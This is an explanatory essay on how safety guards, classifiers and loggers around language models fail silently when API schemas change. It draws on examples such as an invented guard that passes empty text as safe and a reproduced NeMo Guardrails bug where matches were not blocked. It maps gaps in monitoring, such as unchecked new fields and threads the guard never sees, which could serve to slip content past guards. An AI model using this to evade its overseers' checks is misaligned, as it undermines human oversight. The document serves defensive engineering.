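# How safety checks around AI systems silently stop working when interfaces and schemas change

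## How safety checks depend on the interface of the model they watch

Companies that offer chatbots or coding agents usually put other software between their users and the language model, and some of that software is there for safety. A *guard* can block, change or hold a request, a response or a tool call. A tool call is an action the model proposes to take through another program, such as running a command or sending an email. Many guards rely on a *classifier*, a model that gives a text a score or a label such as "unsafe". A *logger* records what the system received, produced and did, so that people can review it later.

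These programs read particular fields in a structured message. The *schema* is the agreed names, types and nesting of those fields. Developers write a guard for one schema, but somebody else usually owns that schema and keeps changing it. After a change, the guard may crash, in which case someone gets an alert and repairs it. It may also keep returning verdicts at its usual speed while checking nothing. This is a *silent failure*, a loss of function that produces no error, alert or visible change in ordinary operation.

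### The path of one request

Suppose an employee asks an office agent to summarise some files and email the result. The application packs the request into a message and sends it to a gateway, a program that forwards requests to one or more model providers. An input guard reads the employee's text before the model gets it. The model answers, often as a stream of small chunks, and proposes tool calls along the way. An approval step lets each call through, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. The tools return their results to the model. An output guard reads the final answer, and a logger records the whole exchange.

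Microsoft's Foundry platform offers safety checks at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and final output. The tool call and tool response checks work only for agents, and only if someone has configured them. According to Microsoft's documentation, a guardrail assigned to an agent overrides the guardrail on its model. If the agent's guardrail doesn't check tool calls for violence, those calls won't be scanned for it, even if the model's guardrail includes that check.

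Anthropic introduced inference hooks in August 2026, which let a customer's own guard check what goes to the model. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, the prompt and its context go to the customer's server first, and the model starts only after the server returns an "allow". Tool results pass the same check. Anthropic sends the server the transcript text, tool calls, tool results and text extracted from attachments, but never image bytes or system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model), so the model may receive a photograph that the guard does not.

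Each component depends on a different part of the interface. An input guard relies on the labels on message fields as well as the words in them. Microsoft, for example, advises customers that its filters perform better when they can tell system, user and assistant text apart. An output guard on a stream must first reassemble the chunks. According to *FailureAtlas*, a catalogue of gateway failures (Pandey and Singh, 2026), the software must track which tool call each chunk continues, and a gateway that treats every chunk as independent can merge the arguments of two calls into one malformed block.

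An approval step reads a tool's name and arguments. When tools come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets servers offer tools to AI agents, the server's operator chooses the names, descriptions and input schemas. Some guards read reasoning text, which a model writes before its answer. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of text. The logger depends on everything upstream, including the guards' verdicts.

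### Who can change what a guard reads

The provider can change a model's interface, often without calling it a breaking change. OpenAI's *API Overview* classes new optional parameters, new response properties and new stream event types as backwards-compatible. Anthropic's *API versions* similarly keeps existing fields within a version but lets the company add optional inputs, output values and stream event types.

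These promises suit applications, since an application that ignores a new field keeps working as before. A guard is also a client, but it has to read everything that reaches the model or the user, so a new place to put text matters to it even when every old place still works.

OpenAI warns that model behaviour may change between snapshots, the dated releases of a model. Such a change can break a guard that expects the model's text in a certain layout. A probe that reads the model's activations depends even more closely on the model, because a new model can produce different activations for the same sentence.

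Then there are the customer's own developers, who may never have met the guard's owner. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for autumn 2026 contain several changes that could reach a guard through them:

- On 21 October Anthropic released client libraries that send a new API version by default. Whoever updates the library moves the traffic to the new version as well.
- Since 2 November a developer can switch on message threads. The provider keeps the conversation on its server and each later request carries only the new messages, so a guard sitting in front of the provider reads "now do the same for the second one" without the first.
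- Since 22 September a developer can define a tool inside a system message halfway through a conversation. An approval rule that consults only the request's main list of tools would miss it.
- Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, omits its reasoning text unless the developer asks for a summary. A guard that reads reasoning would find empty fields after a change of model.

Interface changes affect loggers too. On 24 September Anthropic stopped returning file names and document titles in its compliance activity feed; the fields are now always empty or absent, even for activity from before the change. Anthropic announced all these changes publicly and reported no failed guards in its notes. The notes are evidence of how often the inputs to guards change and who changes them, but not of harm.

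Providers can also move developers from one interface to another. OpenAI recommends its newer Responses interface over the older Chat Completions for all new projects. *Migrate to the Responses API*, OpenAI's guide, explains the main difference, which is that Responses replaces the list of messages with a list of typed items that separates reasoning, tool calls and ordinary messages. Microsoft publishes a similar guide for its customers, and a third-party *OpenAI Responses API Reference* shows the new format for user input.

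| Content | Chat Completions | Responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's text, in a list of parts | part of type `text` | part of type `input_text` |
| Model's answer | `choices[0].message.content` | part of type `output_text`, inside `output` |
| Streamed answer | `choices[0].delta.content` | `response.output_text.delta` events |
| Tool result | message with role `tool` | `function_call_output` item |
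| Earlier turns | sent again each time | can stay on the server, under `previous_response_id` |

Whether a safety check raises an error or fails silently when the response format changes depends on small details of how its code reads the response. Code that reads `choices[0]` will normally raise an error if the response has no `choices`. A loop that selects parts of a certain type will finish without an error even if it finds none.

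### An empty string that passes

Here is that loop in an invented guard. The same user text that used to arrive as a part of type `text` now arrives as a part of type `input_text`.

```
function text_of(message):
    if message.content is a string:
        return message.content
    pieces = []
    for part in message.content:
        if part.type == "text":
            pieces.append(part.text)
        # (1) skip any other type
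    return join(pieces)          # (2) joining nothing gives ""
```

function input_guard(request):
    text  = text_of(request.last_message)
    label = classifier(text)     # (3) "" goes in like any text
    log(request.id, label)       # (4) writes "safe"
    if label == "unsafe":
        return BLOCK
    return ALLOW                 # (5) gateway forwards, status 200
```

At (1), the code could have raised an error on a type it did not recognise. The programmer had a decent reason to leave that out, since messages also contain images and this guard handles only text. At (2), the code could have raised an error when a user's message yielded no text. At (3), the classifier could have rejected an empty input. It labels the input safe, which is correct because an empty string is harmless. At (4), the logger could have recorded how many characters the guard read, and a column of zeros would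 have revealed the fault within the hour. At (5), the gateway could have compared the text the guard inspected with the request about to be forwarded. Without these checks, the model receives the full request and answers, and the application gets HTTP status 200, the code for success.

Casual testing may miss this. OpenAI points out that simple message inputs work unchanged in both interfaces, so if a developer tests the guard with a plain string, the branch at the top of `text_of` handles it and the guard appears to work.

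The model may still refuse the request, and an output guard checks its answer. But the new interface also renames the parts of that answer to `output_text`. If the output guard uses the same helper function, it also reads an empty string. Two layers of defence that depend on the same schema can fail together, so a risk estimate that treats them as independent will be too low.

The loop is an example of *lenient parsing*, which means accepting input that departs from the schema by ignoring, guessing or filling in what does not fit. *Strict parsing* means rejecting or setting aside any input that does not match the schema exactly. The mismatch between the guard and the interface is called *version drift*, and it grows as a model or interface changes from the version a component was built for.

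Lenient parsing is normal and sensible for most programs. Hackage's *Changelog for openai-2.5.2* records that the maintainers of a library for OpenAI's interface added a fallback called `UnknownEvent`, so that an unfamiliar stream event no longer crashes the parser. A library for Anthropic's interface, documented on Docs.rs, reads new values in one header as `Other` until its maintainers update the list. Both libraries record that something unfamiliar arrived, and a guard could act on that. The invented loop discards that information. Anthropic's own servers are strict in some cases. Under the October version, they reject a request with a document block directly in an assistant message and return a 400 error that includes the reason.

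### Four problems that look alike

The invented guard fails because its classifier, which still works, no longer receives its evidence. Other guards fail for different reasons. When harmful text gets past a guard, people tend to blame the classifier, and they may be right. A weak classifier receives the text and mislabels it, and better training or a different threshold can help. In a deliberate attack, someone words or encodes a request so that the classifier or the model makes a mistake. In an outage, the guard gives no verdict, and timeouts and error codes pile up.

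Pasting the harmful text straight into the classifier is a quick way to tell whether the classifier itself failed. If it flags the text there but the deployed guard let it through, the fault lies somewhere on the path to or from the classifier. Classifier benchmarks routinely supply text directly in this way, so a guard can keep an excellent score while receiving no text in production. Liao (2026) makes the same distinction in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, giving the example of a guard that inspects the `messages` field when the text is in `input`. Liao also treats seeing the text and deciding whether to block it as separate steps, because the software can lose a classifier's correct result between them.

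The categories overlap in one case, when someone discovers that a guard skips `input_text` and exploits the gap on purpose. This takes no skill, and ordinary users send unchecked input through the same gap without knowing it exists.

Pandey and Singh distinguish outages from lost evidence by what an operator can observe. Loud failures produce crashes, error codes or failed health checks, while silent ones return status 200 and pass every standard check. They argue that silent failures are more serious because nothing prompts anyone to repair them. This is plausible, but they support it more by argument than by measurement. Their catalogue has five entries, two of them silent, and both authors work for a gateway company.

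Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studies the problem through the history of a single personal-assistant system. In 22 incidents, failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The longest-lasting ones occurred between components, where no test ran, and 67 checks had been running on empty strings for months. Wu takes the idea of "differential observability" from earlier research on cloud computing, where an application performs poorly while the detector meant to notice reports that it is healthy. A lost safety check is even harder to notice because the application still works well for users, who get their answers, perhaps with fewer refusals than before, and have no reason to complain.

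### When a check cannot run

Operators do plan for outages. When a check cannot run, a guard *fails closed* if the system stops traffic and *fails open* if the system lets traffic through. Anthropic lets customers of its inference hooks choose which happens when their server is unreachable, returns an error or takes too long.

Developers disagree about what a safety check should do by default when it fails. One plugin that scans prompts through an outside security service lets the prompt through after any error because, according to its *Design Decisions* documentation, "Security scanning is a guardrail, not a gate". According to the *Fail Modes Guide* on the same site, a related plugin fails closed by default, which reduces availability.

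Neither setting would have applied to the empty string, because both take effect only when there is no verdict, and the invented guard promptly returned one. Strict parsing would turn the unfamiliar part into an error, but the failure setting would then determine whether the request passes. The fail-open plugin lists JSON parse errors (failures to read the structured message itself) among the cases in which it lets requests through. Under such a rule, a strict parser would leave a record of the problem, but the request would still pass.

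For the same reason, a guard's own protocol needs as much scrutiny as the model's. Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration* warned developers during the beta that field names, request shapes and headers might change. If a customer's server used a loop like the one above, it would have kept answering "allow" after such a change, and no error would have triggered a fail-closed setting.

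### Evaluation blindness

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), published in August 2026 by an independent researcher, names and defines the general condition. For a system in a failing state *s* and the set *M* of all measurements its operators have deployed, δ(*s*, *M*) = 1 if at least one measurement falls outside its normal range, and 0 if none does. The operators face evaluation blindness when the system is failing and δ(*s*, *M*) = 0, meaning that everything they measure looks the same as it would if the system were working.

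Bajaj then asks whether measuring more would reveal the failure. Let *M\** be every measurement computable from the system's available signals. If δ(*s*, *M\**) is also 0, no available signal could reveal the failure, and Bajaj calls the blindness structural. If δ(*s*, *M\**) = 1, a known monitor would have caught the failure but nobody had installed it, and Bajaj calls the blindness incidental. The blindness to the empty string is incidental, because comparing the number of characters read with the number forwarded would expose it.

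The boundary is less firm than the notation suggests. Bajaj's main example of structural blindness is a bug in a training library that corrupted the updates to a model while every training curve looked healthy. Bajaj presents the bug as one that only a comparison with the written specification could reveal, yet also lists an audit of the per-token ratios, which the training code computes, as a way to detect it. Whether a failure counts as structurally undetectable depends largely on which signals count as available, and to whom. When a provider withholds reasoning text, a customer's guard cannot find a dangerous plan that appears only there, however well the customer writes the guard, but the provider has the text and could find the plan.

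The definition is more useful than the accompanying statistics. Bajaj classifies 19 of 36 public incidents as silent, but drew the incidents largely from court records, regulators and the press. Bajaj also assigned the labels alone, though a second person checked 20 incidents and agreed on all of them. The collection includes another 14 incidents that Bajaj discloses are synthetic and excludes from the count. The reference list is also unreliable, because it dates several preprints to 2025 when their numbers are from June and July 2026. These problems don't affect the distinction between a monitor that nobody could build and one that nobody installed. For the invented guard, the missing monitor is a line or two of code.

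## The argument over accepting unfamiliar or malformed input

The loop in the invented guard skips any part whose type it does not recognise. Many programmers would have written it that way, following advice that dates from the first internet standards. Postel (1980), in *DoD standard Internet Protocol*, asked programmers to make their software conservative in what it sent and liberal in what it received, advice now known as the robustness principle, or Postel's law. The document was number 760 in the Requests for Comments (RFCs), the series in which internet engineers publish standards and advice.

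Postel used "liberal" in a fairly narrow sense. He wanted programs to accept any datagram (a block of data) that they could interpret, and not to object to technical errors "where the meaning is still clear". He wanted this because different people would write programs from the same specification and might interpret it differently, however explicit he tried to make it.

Allman (2011), in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*, describes how hard it was to get such programs to work together. Before the first InterOp conference opened to the public, engineers from companies that sold the Network File System, a protocol for sharing files between machines, spent 11 days in one room. When they arrived, most products worked only with their own maker's systems and possibly with those of Sun, which had designed the protocol. The engineers argued long into the night over ambiguities in the specification.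 By the end, most of the systems worked with all the others.

By 1989 the advice covered every layer of internet software. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Robustness Principle* reproduces the passage from RFC 1122: "Be liberal in what you accept, and conservative in what you send". According to the passage, programmers should also treat every list of permitted values as incomplete and assume that the network is full of malevolent senders, a warning that people who quote the slogan tend to leave out. If a specification defines four error codes, the software might log a fifth but must not break when it arrives. The invented guard follows that instruction but doesn't log the unfamiliar value.

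### Why programs ignore what they do not know

If every receiver rejected anything unfamiliar, each new version of the message format would force everyone to replace their software at the same time. Orchard (2007), in *Extending and Versioning Languages*, a draft for the World Wide Web Consortium's architecture group, calls this the "big bang" approach. It can put a system out of action for hours or days, and it is practical only when a single authority controls the whole system. It is also often unnecessary, since the old software could have handled the message by skipping the new part.

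The designers of HTML told browser developers from the start to allow for unknown markup, so web developers could later add images to pages without breaking older browsers. The designers of XML 1.0, however, did not specify what a program should do with a later version number. When XML 1.1 appeared, many existing programs failed on any document labeled 1.1, even if it used no new features.

The HTML approach is usually called a *must-ignore rule*, which requires a receiver to accept a message even if it contains parts the receiver does not recognise. Allman gives the example of an imaginary protocol. In version 1, a field X holds the parameter of option A and must otherwise be zero. A tolerant receiver doesn't look at X unless option A is on. Version 2 adds an option B that also uses X. Old receivers can't offer option B, but they keep working, so each side can upgrade when it likes. Allman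 adds that a program relaying messages should ignore what it doesn't understand and pass it on. It must not set X to zero, because it may sit between two version 2 programs that need the value.

Fowler (2011), in *Tolerant Reader*, recommends much the same for web services. A client should take only the elements it needs and assume as little as possible about their location, for instance by searching for an `order` anywhere in the document instead of specifying its full path. The provider can then add fields or move elements without breaking clients. Fowler also suggests that clients give the provider their reading code and its tests, so that the provider can find breaking changes before releasing them.

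Today's AI interfaces depend on this tolerance. Anthropic can add stream event types within a version, but this works only if applications skip the types they don't know. An application that rejected unknown types would break when Anthropic added a harmless one.

The rule applies only when an addition leaves the meaning of everything else unchanged. Orchard makes this a requirement for anyone who designs an extension. If a new part might change the meaning of the old ones, the receiver needs a *must-understand rule* and should stop when it meets something it doesn't know. SOAP, an older message format for web services, combines the two rules. Receivers ignore unknown parts by default, but a sender can mark a part as one the receiver must understand. A commenter on Megginson's (2005) blog post *Must-Ignore and Must-Understand* defends a similar split, arguing that unknown elements from other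 people's vocabularies are safe to skip, but that an unknown element in the format's own vocabulary probably means a new version, in which even the familiar elements may mean something else.

Orchard gives a security specification as an example of a format that might reject all unknown parts. He says little more about that case because the draft is about compatible change.

### How tolerated errors become permanent

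Allman's imaginary protocol has another field, Y, which is reserved for the future and which senders must set to zero. One careless program never sets it, so Y contains whatever happened to be in memory. Another vendor uses the spare field for its own data. Both programs work because tolerant receivers don't check the field. When the designers of version 3 want to give Y a meaning, they discover that too many programs, or one very popular one, already fill it with something else.

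Thomson and Schinazi (2023) build a general argument on this kind of case in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that looks after the internet's long-term technical design, published it as RFC 9413. Thomson and Schinazi agree that software should survive bugs and attacks, but they object to tolerating input that the specification did not provide for. An earlier document from the same board had recommended that programs silently discard faulty input when in doubt.

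When a receiver accepts a faulty message, the sender's programmer doesn't find out about the fault, so it remains. New receivers then have to accept it too, or they won't work with the software already in use. Eventually the fault becomes part of the protocol in practice. Some servers for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, closed the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension. The specification allowed such messages, but these servers were so common that client programmers had to learn about the bug and arrange their messages to avoid it.

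Thomson and Schinazi think there are two stable outcomes. If most existing programs are strict about input, a faulty new program fails at once and its programmer fixes it. If most are tolerant, new programs have to be tolerant too. They generalise from watching widely used protocols and give a handful of examples, but they don't measure how often either outcome occurs.

In *Postel's Law and the Three Ring Circus*, Gaynor describes how the pressure to fix a problem with malformed data can fall on someone who didn't cause it. Suppose a commercial product writes malformed data and a volunteer's open-source program correctly rejects it. Only paying customers can reach the company's support staff, but anyone can file a bug against the open-source program, so the volunteer comes under pressure to make the parser accept the data.

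RFC 9413 recommends that the people who write specifications and the people who implement them keep repairing both the specifications and the implementations. Part of this is "virtuous intolerance", which means raising a fatal error for conditions that the specification doesn't cover, so that somebody notices and fixes them. The error should go to whoever caused it, with enough detail to act on. Thomson and Schinazi credit one such error, `INADEQUATE_SECURITY` in HTTP/2, with improving security on the web. They also accept that strictness will sometimes shut out people who can't or won't update.

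Other internet engineers had criticized an earlier draft. Schulzrinne (2019), in *deprecating Postel's principle- considered harmful*, quotes and joins the exchange. Deborah Brungard replied that routing engineers rely on the principle because they can't replace all their equipment at once. Andrew Malis thought the principle wasn't at fault, because Postel had told senders to be strict and programmers who sent malformed mail were disobeying him out of "incompetence or laziness". Barry Leiba answered that if receivers had been strict from the start, the bad programs would never have worked, and their programmers would have fixed them or given up.

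Malis is right about what Postel wrote, but Leiba's point about incentives still holds, because a rule for senders has little force when every receiver accepts input that breaks it. Schulzrinne adds that programmers often test against one dominant product, ship when they see no errors, and have no good way to reach the developers of other programs.

The claim became milder before publication. In the June 2022 draft, Schinazi (2022), in *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*, the summary still said that for an actively maintained protocol the principle "can, and should, be avoided". The final version has a friendlier title and grants that some interpretations of the principle keep the internet healthy. It had "broad but not unanimous" support on the board. Thomson and Schinazi also limit its scope in ways that matter for AI guards:

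- The advice works only where people can update their software in reasonable time.
- Extensions that a protocol provides for don't fall under the robustness principle at all. If the rules say what a receiver does with a new parameter, then the new parameter is expected input.
- Strict rules can fail too. The Border Gateway Protocol, with which networks tell one another what routes they offer, once required a router to reset its whole connection after one invalid update. But routers pass on data from other routers without checking it, so the neighbour that sent the bad update may not have caused the fault. Few implementers followed the rule. Many dropped only the affected route, and a later standard made that practice official, with a precise action for each kind of error.

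### When two programs read one message differently

The entrenchment argument concerns what tolerance does to a protocol over the years, but Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, make an objection that applies even to a single message. Their approach, *language-theoretic security*, treats the set of valid messages as a formal language and each parser as a machine for recognising it. A sender encodes a meaning *M* as a message *E*(*M*), and the receiver decodes it with a function *D*. If *D*(*E*(*M*)) ≠ *M*, the receiver may do something the sender never intended. If two receivers have different decoders, an attacker can use the same message to show each of them something different.

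Web certificates, the signed documents that let a browser check a site's identity, provide a real example. An attacker asked a certificate authority to sign a certificate for a name that consisted of `www.paypal.com`, a zero byte and `.badguy.com`. The authority's software read the whole string as a name belonging to badguy.com and signed the certificate. Some browsers treated a zero byte as the end of a string, so they read only `www.paypal.com` and accepted the attacker's site as PayPal. Neither program crashed, and the fault came from the difference between two normal conventions for storing text.

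Tolerance makes such differences more likely, because every programmer who repairs or skips bad input does it in their own way. Sassaman and colleagues write that Postel's principle achieves interoperability "at the unfortunate expense of consistent parser behavior", and that this inconsistency weakens security. They also point out that an algorithm can determine whether two simple grammars accept exactly the same messages, but no algorithm can do this in general for nondeterministic context-free grammars, which allow ambiguous nesting, or for more complex ones. No amount of testing can then establish that two parsers agree.

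The closest precedent for an AI guard in this literature is the intrusion detection system, which monitors traffic to a vulnerable machine for attacks. Sassaman and colleagues argue that such a system helps only if it processes input in the same way as the machine it protects, at least wherever an attack could get in. Otherwise it may make matters worse by adding its own bugs. They would prefer designers to simplify the input format and repair the machine. That advice only partly helps with a language model, because a simpler message format doesn't stop a harmful request in plain English. Operators will still need a separate guard, and they will still have to make it process input in the same way as the model.

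I think the mathematical result is less worrying for AI guards than it might first seem, because their messages are usually in JSON, which has a simple grammar.

 

Two parsers can accept the same JSON messages but extract different text from them, as the invented guard and the model behind it do. They differ in which fields they treat as text for the model, and a grammar doesn't specify that.

*A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) proposes a stricter reading of Postel's rule rather than rejecting it. Postel asked programs to accept errors where the meaning is clear, so a message with two plausible meanings falls outside the rule. The paper's replacement is "Be definite about what you accept". It approves of accepting the undefined fifth error code in RFC 1122's example, because a code of fixed length is easy to find and doesn't affect how a program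 reads the rest of the message. A damaged length field is far more dangerous because it changes where every later field begins.

Allman also thinks a program should probably reject a certificate that contains characters outside the permitted set, because they could be a sign of an attack. But if every receiver insisted that Y be zero, nobody could introduce version 3, so he concludes that engineers should apply the principle in moderation. Sassaman and colleagues reply that moderation is possible only if designers keep the message format simple.

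### Why a guard is not an ordinary receiver

These arguments need some adjustment for AI guards, which none of the writers discusses. An ordinary receiver that skips a field usually loses only a feature, because the skipped field can't affect what the receiver does. A guard, however, reads a message so that another program can act on it. If the guard skips a field that the model reads, it can allow content it didn't check.

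Let *R*(*m*) be the content of a message *m* that the receiver acts on, and *G*(*m*) the content that the guard reads. The guard's verdict covers the message only if

*R*(*m*) ⊆ *G*(*m*),

which means that the guard has read everything the receiver acts on. An application that ignores a new field makes *R*(*m*) smaller, which cannot break the condition. A guard that ignores the field leaves it out of *G*(*m*) while *R*(*m*) may still contain it. Meeting the condition doesn't make the verdict correct, because the classifier can still misjudge what it reads.

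Suppose a provider adds a stream event that carries side notes written by the model. Neither the application nor the output guard has code to handle the event, so both skip it. This does no harm at first, because users never see the notes. A month later, the application's developers add a panel that displays them. Users now read text that the guard has never checked, even though neither the guard nor the provider's messages have changed.

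Must-ignore rules are attractive because they let the sender and receiver upgrade in any order. With a guard between them, the upgrade is safe only if the guard can check a new field before the receiver starts using it. Guards on model input usually start out behind, because the provider has to support a new field before any customer can send it. The field can then go unchecked as soon as one developer uses it.

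The table shows how the same response can call for different treatment. Suppose the response contains five things that are new to both the application and its output guard.

| New item in the response | If the application ignores it | If the guard ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count of tokens used | A usage figure is missing | No loss |
| New code for why the answer ended | The answer ends as usual | No loss, unless the code means that more content follows |
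| Event carrying extra text | The user misses the text | Unchecked text, once the application displays it |
| Link to a file the model made | The user can't open the file | An unchecked file, once the application offers it |
| Instruction to replace earlier text | The user sees the old text | The guard checks text that an updated application no longer shows |

Schulzrinne notes that several common formats, including JSON, already have a loose version for general use and a much stricter one for digital signatures, though he finds the duplication less than ideal. Others rely on a signature when deciding whether to trust content, as they do on a guard's verdict. Thomson and Schinazi also warn that tolerance is especially dangerous where security depends on agreement about what the parts of a message mean.

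SOAP lets the sender mark which parts of a message the receiver must understand, but that would not help much here. The sender marks the parts the receiver needs to respond properly. The side notes are optional for the application, so nobody would mark them, even though the guard needs them. On the input side, the sender may be the person whose request the guard is supposed to stop.

### What a guard can do with an unknown field

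A guard that finds an unknown field can remove it instead of ignoring it or blocking the message. Orchard distinguishes must-ignore rules under which a program removes content it doesn't recognise from rules under which it preserves that content. Under early versions of HTML, programs removed unknown tags. Under HTTP, transparent proxies, which are programs that relay web traffic, are supposed to forward unknown headers.

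If a guard rebuilds the outgoing message from only the parts it has read, the receiver can't act on anything else, so the condition *R*(*m*) ⊆ *G*(*m*) holds by construction. Allman's advice to pass on whatever a program doesn't understand is right for a relay but wrong for a guard. However, if the guard strips out a document and forwards "summarise the attached", the model may answer without the document or summarise the wrong file. A guard that receives only a copy of the message and returns a verdict can't remove anything.

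Orchard's draft also distinguishes two ways to ignore an unknown element. A program can ignore the element and everything inside it, as most data applications do, or ignore only the wrapper and process the contents, as HTML browsers do. The unfamiliar `input_text` part still kept its words in a field called `text`, so if the invented guard's loop had ignored the label and read that field, the classifier would have received the request.

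Fowler's advice to search for an element anywhere has a similar effect. A guard that collects every string in a message will keep working after many changes that would stop a guard with a fixed path from finding the text. This tolerant design is good for this purpose, but it also passes identifiers and other irrelevant strings to the classifier, which may cause false alarms. It still misses text inside images, and it misses conversation history that stays on the provider's server. A search for one particular name, such as `text`, finds nothing if the provider renames the field, and it is easy to mistake that empty result for a sign that the message is safe.

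### How far the objections carry over

The entrenchment argument applies only partly here. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly reserved the right to add fields, so a new field is not an error that could become entrenched. Under RFC 9413, it is designed extension. A customer whose guard rejects the new field won't make the provider withdraw it. The argument fits tool servers better, since many small developers write them and some will send malformed data. Gaynor's account of misplaced complaints probably applies too. When a guard blocks a legitimate request, users will blame the guard's maintainers and press them to loosen it.

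Virtuous intolerance also works for guards. In RFC 9413, the error prompts the sender's programmer to fix the sender, but when a guard raises an error on an unfamiliar field, its own operator learns that the guard is out of date. This is still useful, because the operator would have no reason to check a guard that skipped the field.

The argument of Sassaman and colleagues applies most directly. The certificate authority approved one reading of a name, and the browser acted on another. In the same way, a guard can approve one reading of an input while the model acts on another. The certificate case needed a clever attacker, but a schema change can produce the same mismatch in every ordinary request.

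There is also a serious case against strict guards. The advice in RFC 9413 depends on people being able to update their software, and an operator who needs three weeks to approve a guard update would block legitimate traffic for that long. The routing example suggests that people may work around a rule whose penalty is out of proportion to the fault, so an operator who has suffered several such outages may set the guard to fail open or remove it. How often a strict rule would fire depends on how often interfaces change, which is partly measurable from the release histories of agent tools, and careful engineering can reduce the damage. These outages are a reason to look for a response short of blocking everything, but they don't make ignoring the unfamiliar field any safer.

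### Metadata and advisory logs

A guard can safely ignore fields that never reach the model or the user, such as a token count or a timestamp that only the billing software reads. Blocking a request over one of these fields would cause an outage without improving safety.

A guard can't reliably tell whether an unfamiliar field is harmless metadata. A file name looks like metadata, but if the provider shows it to the model, someone can write instructions in it. Size isn't a reliable sign either. The field `previous_response_id` in OpenAI's Responses interface contains only a short identifier, yet it brings a whole stored conversation into the request. This field fails the test that Sassaman and colleagues apply to the fifth error code, because it changes what the rest of the message means. So a guard can safely ignore metadata that its developers have already looked up and listed, but it should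 treat an unknown field that resembles metadata as cautiously as any other unknown field.

Tolerance is usually the better choice for a logger. If it rejects a record because of one strange field, reviewers lose the whole record, including the parts the logger understood. It is better for the logger to store the original message and mark what it could not interpret. Orchard points out that this is compatible with a must-ignore rule, which forbids a program to fail over an unknown part but allows it to log that part.

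This holds while the log is advisory, meaning that no request waits for it and people consult it alongside other evidence. It stops holding when an automatic alert uses fields extracted from the log, or when a reviewer takes a week without flagged entries as evidence that nothing happened. In either case, a field the logger skipped has the same effect as one a guard skipped, except that the harmful action has already taken place.

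## Guardrail bugs reproduced before and after their repair

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library from NVIDIA, can search an application's messages for forbidden patterns. NVIDIA suggests using it to block keywords and catch Social Security or credit card numbers in user input, the model's answers or documents retrieved for the model. In one version of the library, the detector found a forbidden pattern in an answer and returned a positive result, but the library let the answer through anyway.

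Liao reproduced this bug by running the same text through the versions just before and just after the repair. It is one of 18 bugs in Liao's study of *monitor-validity failures*, in which a safety check keeps running but either the evidence never reaches the check or the check's result never reaches the decision. These bugs are in software that developers could download and use, whereas the guard with the empty string was invented.

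### A match that never became a block

According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions*, the pattern detector returns a record with three fields: `is_match`, which is true or false; the text it checked; and a list of the patterns that matched. At the time, the library relied on an *output mapping*, a short function that takes a detector's result and returns true if the library should block, but the pattern detector didn't have one.

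Liao describes the missing mapping but not what the library did without it. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping* documents a fallback rule that probably explains the bug:

```
function blocked_by_fallback(result):
    if result is true or false:
        return not result       # true means "allowed"
    if result is a number:
        return result < 0.5     # a high number means "allowed"
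    return false                # anything else: allow
```

A record is neither a boolean nor a number, so the code handles it on the last line, whatever `is_match` contains. The table compares the record with two simpler results a detector might have returned.

| What the detector returns | Forbidden text | Harmless text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record with `is_match` | allowed | allowed |
| `true` for a match, `false` otherwise | allowed | blocked |
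| `1` for a match, `0` otherwise | allowed | blocked |

All three let the forbidden text through, but a detector of the second or third kind would also have blocked every harmless answer, and somebody would have looked into it the same day. With the record, the application behaved normally. The fallback is lenient parsing inside the guard, because it treated a type of result it had no rule for as "allowed".

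The first repair gave the detector its own mapping, which returns true when a pattern has matched. Any other detector that returned a record and had no mapping still used the fallback. NVIDIA later removed the fallback too. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24.0 dropped output mappings altogether, and code that still supplies one now raises an error. NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* explains that built-in checks must instead return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the text (replace part of it). The library no longer infers a decision from a boolean, a number or a record.

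In the same release, NVIDIA fixed a service that developers call to check messages. The service used to return a pass when the requested checks could not run on the messages supplied. It now returns an error.

Two gaps remain in the new design. Developers who write their own checks can still return an ordinary value, but they must then write the code that acts on it. NVIDIA's documentation also warns that streaming output does not apply a transform's rewrite, so developers who read it can plan around the limitation. If a check correctly decides to black out a card number in a streamed answer, the user apparently still receives the number.

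### Canary contracts

A public repair does not prove that a safety check was broken, because developers may describe a change as a guardrail fix when it adds a feature or reorganises working code. Liao therefore needed a test to separate fixes for real failures from other changes described as fixes.

The test uses a *canary*, a harmless marked input that a working check must catch. Liao calls the full set-up a *canary contract*. It has five parts, shown here for the NeMo bug:

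- **The two versions.** Liao runs the code immediately before the repair, called the parent, and the code immediately after it.
- **The boundary.** This is the protection that the developers already meant to provide, in this case that a forbidden pattern in an answer leads to a block.
- **The canary.** A string that matches the pattern goes only where the repair changed something.
- **The visibility check.** Did the detector report a match?
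- **The decision check.** Did the library block the answer?

For other bugs the canary was the name of a forbidden tool, a tool argument, a made-up credential or a snippet of vulnerable code. The canary doesn't need to be persuasive or well disguised, because the test checks whether the text arrives. Liao excluded any candidate whose outcome depended on what a model generated, so the results should be the same on every run.

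Placing the canary is the difficult part. If a tester puts it in every field of the request, the invented guard finds it in an old field and blocks the request, so the test passes even though the guard never reads the new field. A useful test would put the canary only in a part of type `input_text`. For the same reason, a standard collection of harmful prompts is a poor substitute, however harmful the prompts are.

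Visibility and decision can come out in four combinations:

| Check sees the canary | Intended action follows | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | The evidence got lost on the way to the check |
| Yes | No | The result got lost on the way to the decision |
| Yes | Yes | The path works |
| No | Yes | Something else triggered the action, so the test is faulty |

Liao counted a bug only if the monitoring code ran in the parent version, the parent missed the canary (in visibility or in decision), and the repaired version corrected that same miss. This rule excluded crashes and checks that failed closed. Liao also excluded repairs that the maintainers never accepted, ordinary new features, and general bugs in login or rate limiting.

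Someone also has to judge whether the developers intended the protection, because otherwise any missing feature could count as a safety failure. Liao's main evidence of intent was an existing test for eight of the 18 bugs, public discussion of the problem or its repair for five, and configuration settings or documentation for four. For the remaining bug, it was that the software already protected an equivalent path.

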